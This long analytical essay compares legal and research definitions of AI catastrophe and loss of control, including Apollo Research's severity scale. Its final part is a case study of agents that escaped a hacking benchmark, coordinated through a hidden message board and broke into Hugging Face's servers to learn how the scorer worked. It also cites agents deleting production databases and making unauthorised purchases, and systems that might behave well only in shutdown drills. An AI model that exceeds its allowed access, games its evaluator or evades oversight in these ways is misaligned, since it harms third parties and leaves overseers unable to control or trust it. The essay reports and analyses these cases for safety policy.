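If a model acting without supervision launched a cyberattack on a hospital network and 49 patients died, the deaths alone would fall below every threshold in the table. But the state laws seem to count deaths and serious injuries together, so two seriously injured survivors would bring the total to 51 and make the attack a catastrophe in law. With one seriously injured survivor, the total would be exactly 50, which does not meet the threshold of "more than 50". The Future of Privacy Forum's summary incorrectly gives the threshold as "50 or more people", which would include this case.

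New York's reporting rules have a lower threshold. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred, and a loss of control that injures a single person qualifies. If the hospital attack didn't involve a loss of control, the developer would have to decide whether the deaths were harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". An attack that could have killed hundreds but killed 49 might or might not qualify.

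None of this need be a problem for fault tree analysis, just as "several hundred lives" was not a problem in the airliner example. Whether an attack kills 49 or 51 patients may depend on how many were in intensive care that night, but its causes are the same either way. It would be a mistake to discard the 49-death attack because it fell below the threshold, since it would be analysts' best evidence about the 51-death attack.

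The second case is harder. A group gets expert-level help from a model, makes one batch of poison, and releases it in ten cities over ten weeks, killing 30 people each time. If the releases count as one incident, that incident killed 300 people, six times the legal threshold, but if each release is a separate incident, none reaches the threshold. The state laws refer to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and the model helped with the batch only once, which favours counting one incident. But if the group went back to the model for help with each release, the same wording could support counting ten.

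An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered this case. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes the draft's phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and ten releases from one batch by one group are plainly a scheme. The 300 deaths would also have passed the draft's threshold of more than 100 people. The final law has a lower threshold and a narrower definition of what counts as one event, so it covers more single disasters but is less clear about campaigns.

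Unlike the 49-death case, this one affects the analysis, because the probabilities of linked events have to be calculated together. Suppose each release has a one in 100 chance of happening. If the ten were independent, the chance of all ten would be (10⁻²)¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If one batch, with a one in 100 chance of existing, makes all ten possible, the chance of 300 deaths could be close to 10⁻². A team that treated the releases as ten separate small incidents could greatly underestimate the risk, as engineers can when they ignore a common cause of failure.

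Defining an incident by its shared cause would cover a case that even the draft wording might miss, in which ten unconnected groups use the same published trick to get past a model's safeguards. They have no common scheme, but a developer could stop them all with one fix. However, investigators would have to work out the causes before anyone could say whether the loss had occurred, which reverses the order of a top-down analysis. Counting all deaths within a fixed period, such as a year, avoids that problem but adds up unrelated accidents, so a model with enough users might reach 51 deaths without any single event that people would call a catastrophe.

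### A curve in place of a cut-off

Instead of using a single number, risk analysts can describe risk as a probability distribution, which Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, presents as the chances that losses exceed different levels. An exceedance curve plots the yearly chance of exceeding each loss against the size of that loss.

To see how the curve works, suppose analysts find only four ways an AI system could kill people and estimate how often each would happen.

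| Scenario | Deaths | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Once in 10 years |
| B | 49 | Once in 50 years |
| C | 300 | Once in 1,000 years |
| D | 5,000 | Once in 100,000 years |

To find one point on the curve, the analysts add the frequencies of every scenario above that level:

More than 10 deaths: 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.121 a year, or once in 8 years

More than 40 deaths: 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.021 a year, or once in 48 years

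More than 50 deaths: 0.001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101 a year, or once in 990 years

More than 1,000 deaths: 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years

A regulator who looked only at the 50-death point would think the system about twenty times safer than a regulator who looked only at the 40-death point would. The first regulator also could not distinguish this system from one whose only accident, once in 990 years, killed 5,000 people. An average is no better, because the worst scenario accounts for 1.5 percent of the expected 3.33 deaths a year (2 from A, 0.98 from B, 0.3 from C and 0.05 from D). Paté-Cornell considers expected values insufficient because a cautious decision maker gives extra weight to the extremes.

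Nuclear regulators specify a harm and how often they will tolerate it, whereas the state laws specify a harm and require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". With a curve, a regulator could set a frequency limit for each level of harm, for instance that accidents killing more than 50 people should happen less than once in 1,000 years. The ten linked releases would still be a problem, because they could be plotted as one event of 300 deaths or as ten of 30. Plotting total deaths per year avoids that choice, but has the drawback already described.

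According to Paté-Cornell, the analysts would need classes of failure scenario as complete as knowledge allows, a probability and a range of consequences for each, and the dependencies among them, including outside events that affect several safeguards at once. They would also have to represent the extremes, however unlikely. They can draw evidence from operating records, data on similar systems elsewhere, tests, models and expert opinion.

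Records alone will not be enough to show that disasters are rare. If disasters occur at random at a steady rate, *n* years without one show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n* a year. Five years without a disaster are therefore compatible with one every other year. To demonstrate a rate below once in 1,000 years, developers would need about 3,000 disaster-free years with unchanged technology.

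Nuclear analysts faced the same shortage and built their estimates piece by piece. Paté-Cornell notes that when engineers designed the first nuclear power plants, their best source of experience was the Navy's submarine reactors. AI analysts could use records of past cyberattacks and poisonings to estimate how often people try such things and how often they fail. How much a model would help attackers is much less certain. Expert opinion could fill the gap, but Paté-Cornell advises relying on experts only for matters in which they have real experience, and nobody has experience of a mass killing made possible by a frontier model.

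Incident reports should provide data for the low end of the curve. From 2028, a new office in New York must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The reports will include any loss of control that causes an injury. A poisoning that killed five people with a model's help does not clearly qualify, so there may still be no low-end data on deliberate misuse.

### Capability thresholds as warning signs

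Developers look for warning signs in a model so they can tell whether it is dangerous before it contributes to any deaths. The New York and Illinois laws require the largest developers to define and assess thresholds for identifying whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but let the developers choose the thresholds.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the 50-death figure once and then uses capability tiers. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without a human. To decide whether a model has reached a tier, OpenAI runs tests that it describes as measuring proxies. OpenAI thus translates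 deaths into tiers and tiers into test scores, much as reactor analysts translate public harm into core damage and core damage into cladding temperature.

Reactor analysts can support each of those steps with physics and experiments. A capability threshold is much weaker than core damage on the same conditions, starting with whether anyone can recognize that it has been reached. OpenAI states that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. The final decision is "a holistic judgment". The date of that decision also doesn't show when the model became capable, because OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Better tools and prompting may draw out more later. The company partly compensates by being cautious, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule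 that out.

Coverage is uneven. Tier 1 for cyber offence includes material help to active operations that use known methods of attack, which matters because known methods could shut down a hospital just as new ones could. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, so the gap is at least disclosed.

The weakest part is the link to the harm. For misuse, a simple model of it would be:

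Extra disasters per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

If there are 20 attempts a year and the model raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100, it adds an expected 0.18 disasters a year. A company could learn something about the rise in the chance of success by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. It would know very little about the number of attempts, which might also rise because the model had made success more likely. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm in three of its four categories, all but manipulation, but its framework contains no figures. Outsiders therefore cannot test the link as they can test the one-in-twenty assumption behind the large early release guideline.

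Without a tested link, the thresholds can't be calibrated either. OpenAI's two definitions of serious harm differ by a factor of about 40 or more in the number of deaths. If its thresholds were based on an acceptable chance of harm, they should reflect that difference. Neither framework derives its thresholds from a death toll.

OpenAI acknowledges some of what its tiers leave out, such as manipulation, where its work is at an early stage and it expects to rely on monitoring after release. A wider gap lies in its rules for which capabilities to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. These rules exclude harms that are hard to measure from the main tracking system, however serious they are, along with harms that are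 both slow and reversible.

A capability also differs from core damage because no operator ever wants core damage, whereas a model's skill at biology or programming is part of what customers pay for. "Model can do expert biology" therefore fails as a hazard for the same reason as Leveson and Thomas's "aircraft in flight". Capability thresholds make more sense as triggers for precautions, which is largely how OpenAI uses them. Its rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards reduce that risk.

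A better surrogate event would combine the capability with a failure of the precautions, for example "a person whom the developer has not vetted obtains working help with a biological weapon from a Tier 2 model". Investigators could often confirm and date such an event from the developer's logs. The event is also a direct step toward the loss and would happen more often than the loss, so analysts could gradually learn how often the event leads to the loss. This would not work for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because people can run it on their own machines, where the developer has no logs.

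## Loss of control: rival definitions and Apollo Research's severity scale

In the three state laws, evading the control of the developer or user is one of the ways a model can cause a catastrophe. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident, separate from harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer who must report loss of control before anyone dies needs a definition that does not depend on deaths. Several bodies have published definitions, but they disagree about what counts as losing control.

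### Four published definitions

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) shows developers how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. One of the systemic risks they must assess is loss of control, which, according to the Code, arises when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the rest of the passage, which lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the same wording in its example *Safety and Security Framework* (2025).

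Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts write the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review for governments. In the 2025 edition, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" to regaining it. The 2026 edition defines loss of control in two ways. Its summary keeps the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes a definition from the same edition in which "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

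Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill lists seven kinds of AI behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". The first six are acting contrary to instructions or programming, deviating from rules, altering safety constraints without authorisation, operating beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals, and subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The seventh, any other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, is the only one that mentions harm.

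*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

| Definition | Must control be hard to regain? | Is one act of disobedience enough? | What kind of system? |
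|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | No | On a literal reading, yes | A general-purpose model |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Yes, there must be no clear path | No | One or more general-purpose systems |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 (as Gruetzemacher quotes it) | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No | One or more general-purpose systems |
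| U.S. Senate bill | No | Yes | Any AI model, program or tool |
| Somani and colleagues | Not stated | Only if oversight fails and unintended consequences follow | An autonomous, general-purpose AI |

### Recovery, reliability and capability

The two wordings in the International AI Safety Report set different tests for loss of control. Whether there is "no clear path" depends on what people know at the time. Engineers who see no way to stop a system may find one two days later, and observers could reasonably disagree about whether they had lost control in the meantime. "Extremely costly" refers to the expense of regaining control. Engineers may know exactly how to stop a system, for instance by shutting down a country's data centres, and still face an enormous bill. That case meets the newer wording but arguably not the older one, because the path is clear. "Impossible" is harder still to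 apply, since nobody can confirm it while people are trying to regain control, and a single success would disprove it.

The definitions in the Code and the Senate bill have no condition about recovery, so a loss of control that lasts a minute still counts. Whether an incident qualifies then depends on how badly the system has to behave. No current AI system follows every instruction, so if "reliably" in the Code meant "always", every model would be out of control on the day of its release. The Senate bill does not have the word "reliably", and a chatbot that writes 120 words after its operator has told it to stop at 100 has behaved contrary to its instructions. The bill would have the Department of Energy collect data on how likely loss-of-control incidents are for each advanced system. Under a literal reading, that likelihood would be close to 100 percent for all of them, which would not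 help Congress tell a dangerous system from a harmless one.

The Code's wording also doesn't settle whether people lose control of a model when they lose any one of the abilities to direct, modify or shut it down, or only when they lose all three. A fault tree analyst would have to decide this immediately, because the first reading calls for an OR gate and the second for an AND gate. A system that ignores instructions but can still be shut down is out of control under the OR reading and under control under the AND reading. The OR reading would also, oddly, count most companies that rent a model from its developer as having lost control, because they could never modify it in the first place.

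The senators may have defined loss of control broadly to catch early signs of trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control. Under the Senate bill, a system that subverts its shutdown mechanism has already caused a loss of control. If the behaviour is an early warning, it belongs below the top event in a fault tree, and other failures must also occur before nobody can stop the system. If it is the top event, as under the bill, analysts work back to its causes and never examine those other failures.

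The definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. The Senate bill's definition of an AI system covers any "model, program, or tool", so a spam filter that breaks its rules would qualify. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by contrast, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control as it defines it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found an even wider range in the literature. Some writers reserve "loss of control" for machines more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

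Definitions that require a certain level of intelligence do badly on the cause test. Analysts who start from "a superintelligent system escapes control" will not ask how a much less capable system could escape control after its operators had stopped checking its work. Somani and colleagues' definition has a similar problem because it includes failed oversight, which is one possible cause of losing control. The Code mostly avoids this by separately listing the sources from which the risk "may emerge".

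The definitions also differ in scope. Suppose criminals steal a model and run it on their own servers, where it does whatever they ask and the developer can no longer shut it down. The International AI Safety Report's definition would not count this as loss of control, because it requires the system to be outside *anyone's* control and the criminals control it. Under the Senate bill the theft could qualify, since the model now breaks its designers' rules. The Code refers only to "humans", which could mean the developer, the thieves or people in general. A definition has to specify whose control matters, because an analyst studying theft would look for different causes than one studying disobedient machines.

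### How Apollo Research sorted the scenarios

Stix and colleagues published their study in November 2025 because they thought policymakers had no definition of loss of control they could act on. They first looked for one in other industries, but concluded that the meanings there were too varied to transfer to AI. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In car safety, it can mean a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

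They then reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios. A passage counted if it described in detail the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. The researchers kept scenarios that could reasonably fit at least one of the four definitions in the Code, the Senate bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. This left 40 loss-of-control scenarios.

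Finally, the researchers kept only scenarios whose cost they could estimate, using either a published estimate for the same or a very similar event, or a rough calculation of their own where there was enough detail. Twelve scenarios passed, six by each method. Four end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involves large-scale war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation.

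Stix and colleagues plotted the twelve on a graph with axes for severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and any damaging process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

Apollo Research divided the graph into three categories. "Deviation" covers events that cause limited harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the twelve scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict, and none was a Deviation.

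One Bounded scenario, which they take from Kalra and Boudreaux, has an AI system locking administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. At first there is no clear path to regaining control, but people eventually regain it.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided which events were serious enough to count as national-level. Its threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion in economic losses, which Stix and colleagues adjust for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They define the top of the scale as existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no figure for this in the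 literature, so they set it at $550 trillion for illustration.

### From dollars to a score out of 100

The costs of the twelve scenarios run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. On an ordinary scale, where $550 trillion scores 100, the $30 billion scenario would score about 0.005 and disappear into the corner of the graph. Stix and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. They set $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100:

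Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The logarithm in the denominator is about 14.74, so every tenfold rise in cost adds 100 ÷ 14.74, or about 6.8 points. For the lower boundary:

log₁₀(1.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.146, and 100 × 9.146 ÷ 14.74 ≈ 62

The boundary is at 62 of 100 on the graph, so the arithmetic is right. Some other values show how to read the scale:

| Cost | Score |
|---|---|
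| $1 million | 41 |
| $23 million | 50 |
| $1.4 billion (lower boundary) | 62 |
| $30 billion (cheapest of the twelve scenarios) | 71 |
| $1 trillion | 81 |
| $550 trillion | 100 |

A score of 50 corresponds to a loss of about $23 million, far less than half the loss from extinction. The scores also depend on the choice of $1 as the bottom of the scale. If the researchers had started at $1 million, the lower boundary would have been 36, even though the events were the same. They call the units arbitrary, and the graph is useful only for showing the order of the scenarios and the multiples between them.

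### One price for two axes

Because the scenarios say little about how long the harm would last, Stix and colleagues use the same economic estimate for severity and for persistence. All twelve scenarios therefore lie on the diagonal of the graph that plots one against the other.

The researchers argue that cost is a reasonable proxy for both severity and persistence. Costs rose with severity in studies of power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes, and with duration in studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. This supports a correlation, but it does not make severity and persistence the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent and say only that they are nearly so for these twelve.

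The formula can give the wrong result about how hard an event is to control. Suppose an AI trading system loses $2 billion in ten minutes before its owners switch it off. The formula gives it 63 on both axes, just inside Bounded, although its owners had no trouble stopping it. Now suppose a model copies itself onto thousands of servers, where nobody can remove it, and uses $100,000 worth of computing time without doing other damage. It scores 34 on both axes and counts as a Deviation, a category for events that are relatively easy to contain.

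Even a separate measure of persistence would have to distinguish control of the AI from control of the harm. If an AI helps release an engineered virus and its operators delete the AI the next morning, they have regained control of it, but the pandemic continues. Stix and colleagues would count the pandemic toward persistence. The International AI Safety Report's definition would not, however long the virus spread, because the AI was no longer operating outside anyone's control.

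The twelve scenarios also provide little evidence for putting the lower boundary at $1.4 billion. None of them costs between $1.4 billion and $30 billion, so any boundary below $30 billion would sort them in the same way. The 2011 assessment that Stix and colleagues use as their source has several thresholds, and it required only $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A $500 million attack by an AI system on an electricity grid could thus be a national-level event in the assessment and a Deviation in the taxonomy. Stix and colleagues deliberately chose the highest economic threshold. That choice is defensible for a report about national security, but the threshold has no particular connection with control.

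The Bounded category runs from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, a factor of nearly 400,000. A regional blackout and a war that killed a tenth of humanity could both fall within it, and no government would prepare for them the same way. Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries is exact and expect later researchers to divide this category further.

The upper boundary depends on how analysts price lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, $550 trillion comes to roughly $67,000 per person. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a pandemic that killed 55 million people would cost $550 trillion and so reach the same boundary as extinction. The verbal definition of Strict separates the two better than the dollar figure does, because people can recover from a pandemic but not from extinction.

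Pricing also affected which scenarios appeared on the graph. Stix and colleagues point out in a footnote that extinction is easy to price because it has a clear outcome. They left out other scenarios because the uncertainty was too great for a meaningful estimate, and they excluded human disempowerment, in which people gradually lose influence over their own societies, because of its "uncertain nature". The finding that most loss-of-control scenarios are Bounded therefore applies only to the 12 they could price, of the 40 they found.

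### Why the study leaves out small events

Stix and colleagues discuss two real incidents that a literal reading of the Code would include, because the user could not "reliably direct" the system. In one, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to make changes. In the other, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Both would also be loss-of-control scenarios under the Senate bill, since the systems disobeyed instructions. Neither would meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily.

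The researchers classify both incidents as Deviations, which they do not count as loss of control. They argue that the Code's drafters cannot have meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Systemic risks must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be capable of spreading through the value chain, and a single unwanted purchase does not meet these conditions. This is a persuasive reading of the Code, but it covers only the events European regulators should worry about. An analyst of a company's own systems may reasonably worry about smaller ones.

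They also argue that because none of the concrete scenarios they took from the literature falls below the $1.4 billion line, the term must refer to something bigger. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Stix and colleagues chose works that reflect on the implications of future AI progress, and such works rarely describe small losses like a lost database. The absence of small events may reflect what these writers find worth describing rather than what the term means. In aviation, an aircraft can be out of control without anyone being hurt, and pilots who recover from it still report a loss of control.

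Stix and colleagues also have a practical worry that if every malfunction counts as a loss of control, people will "cry wolf" and stop taking the larger threat seriously. But they accept that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. Safety engineers would want records of both kinds of event, because a near miss and a crash can have the same causes. Investigating a wiped database may reveal how an agent got permission to delete things it should not have been able to touch.

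### Degrees of control in 2026

Several researchers have since treated loss of control as a matter of degree, but they disagree about what the degrees should measure. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, say that people lose control when an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, in which analysts decide beforehand which signs to look for and then watch for them. Their seven signs include scheming, deception, acting to avoid shutdown, and acquiring resources without permission.

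The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen the signs only in experiments. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several signs in a single case, evidence of concealment, or measurable harm. At Level 5, the control mechanisms have broken down, corrective measures do not work, and there is large-scale harm.

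Only Level 5 of Apollo Research's scale describes control failing. The lower levels mostly describe how often and where people have seen worrying behaviour. Minor deception by many chatbots could therefore meet Level 4 even if operators could still shut down every one of them. A single system could also reach Level 5 with no earlier incident in ordinary use. The levels may work well for alerting policymakers, but a hazard analyst could not use them to judge how much control an operator still had over a particular system.

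Gruetzemacher's degrees of loss of control depend on recovery. He uses the 2026 definition, in which recovery is either "extremely costly" or "impossible", and plans a response only for the extremely costly cases. For the impossible ones, he recommends changing the world in advance so that recovery becomes possible, for example by giving people a physical way to cut power to data centres that no software can override. The same AI behaviour could therefore be an impossible case in a country without such a switch and an extremely costly one in a country with it. This suits hazard analysis because it places part of the problem in the surrounding system, where engineers can act, but it also means that observers cannot classify an event from the AI's behaviour alone.

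Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. He defines three classes of severity, numbered 0 to 2, with a response for each. In an adversarial Class 2 incident, governments might shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic collateral damage to avoid an existential outcome. Responses to an accidental Class 0 incident include automated kill switches and checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. Class 0 fits the definition poorly, because if a kill switch ends an incident, regaining control was not extremely costly.

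Gruetzemacher's definition refers to the cost of regaining control, which can differ greatly from the cost of the harm in Stix and colleagues' graph. Removing a system that had done almost no damage might still require a national internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher notes that any serious incident would impose both kinds of cost, and an analyst should record them separately.

Damage plays a smaller part in two other approaches. Gruetzemacher, Whittlestone and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, build their 2026 definition from three conditions: misalignment, corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction) and empowerment. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe two routes to losing control. In one, an AI agent escapes and acquires resources on its own, which current systems have not fully shown they can do. In the other,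 an institution deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. Bollinger and colleagues say this route needs "no capability that does not already exist".

Their example is a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Staff gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, and doing so caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues think the agent was working as designed. In June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, they nevertheless wrote that nobody had confirmed a real loss-of-control incident. Thousands of incidents would have met the Senate bill's definition.

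### Finding the moment when control is lost

Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to pinpoint when it happens, particularly in advance. People might already be on a path to disaster before any damage appears. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), an interview with Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors, the interviewers borrow Hemingway's line that bankruptcy comes "gradually, and then suddenly".

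Bollinger and colleagues describe how the gradual part could happen. As agents prove useful, operators check their work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and unintentionally hand over decisions. Suppose a bank's engineers review every change an agent makes to the payment software. A year later they review one in ten, and after another year none. Then the last engineer who understands the software leaves. When the agent later does something harmful, nobody at the bank knows how to stop it without stopping all payments.

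The loss of control could be dated to at least three moments: when the engineer left, when the staff first tried and failed to stop the agent, or when the harm began. The engineer's departure is the best choice for a top-down analysis, because from then on the bank could not have stopped the agent even if it had tried. Reliability engineers deal with the same problem in backup equipment. If a spare pump seizes in March and nobody notices until it is needed in June, the failure still dates from March.

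Engineers find such hidden failures by testing the equipment regularly, and operators could do the same with AI systems. If a monthly drill to shut down the agent works in March and fails in April, the bank lost control at some point between the two. Based on this drill, an analyst could word the loss as "an authorised person orders the system to stop, and it is still acting T minutes later". Informed observers could agree on whether and when this had happened, and the wording does not depend on how clever the system is or what damage it does. Analysts would need to justify the value of T, as they do the pump counts in nuclear fault trees. T might be seconds for a trading system and a day for one that drafts reports.

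This wording misses losses of control in which nobody ever gives the order because people have come to depend on the system too much to consider stopping it. A drill may also give the wrong answer if the system can tell that it is a drill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists awareness of being tested among the growing tendencies that undermine control. A system with that tendency might stop promptly in every monthly drill but keep going when it really needed to be stopped.

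## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, judged by each definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts that agree on most facts. The intrusion is therefore a good case for applying the verdict test. If people who accept the same facts still disagree about whether anyone lost control, the definitions are probably at fault.

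### From a note on a server to an intrusion

Each agent was an AI model with software tools and a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which the model must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access and did not intend them to communicate with one another.

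According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, similar behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent missing a file left a note on an internal server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. On 26 May agents gained access to the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. The server crashed on 4 July under the load from the agents. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

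By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to parts of its internal systems. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found about 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Agents noted in their recorded reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of them joined in anyway, though a few refused.

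The accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI (2026) first described them as trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer the scorer wanted, but expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

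### How the companies found out, and what the agents reached

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already cancelled two while responding to the break-in (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

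OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests shortly after the alert and announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running and shut it down.

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained complete control of at least one machine, took passwords and keys for several internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached the live service. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to relate to hacking benchmarks. The agents copied some private evaluation data into public datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.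 It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police.

The evidence about the agents' behaviour is better than the evidence about the damage. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, though most seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity. They had to rely heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that these copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The extent of the break-in was outside their remit, so the damage figures come mostly from the two companies' own investigations.

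### The verdicts

The table applies the definitions of loss of control to the Hugging Face intrusion. It also applies Apollo Research's scale, the incident category in California's SB 53, and the failed stop order, a wording suggested in the discussion of shutdown drills.

| Definition or category | Did the event meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Undetermined | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, but it could shut them down |
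| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control, which was to end the tests |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 (as Gruetzemacher quotes it) | No | Ending the tests was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
| U.S. Senate bill | Yes | The agents disobeyed their instructions and went beyond their intended scope |
| Somani and colleagues | Undetermined | Oversight failed, but people can disagree about whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic" |
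| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Undetermined | OpenAI could stop the agents, but nobody could undo the copying of private data |
| Apollo Research's scale (Bounded or Strict) | No | The cost was almost certainly far below $1.4 billion, which makes it a Deviation |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | No | A state official found that it fell below the reporting threshold |
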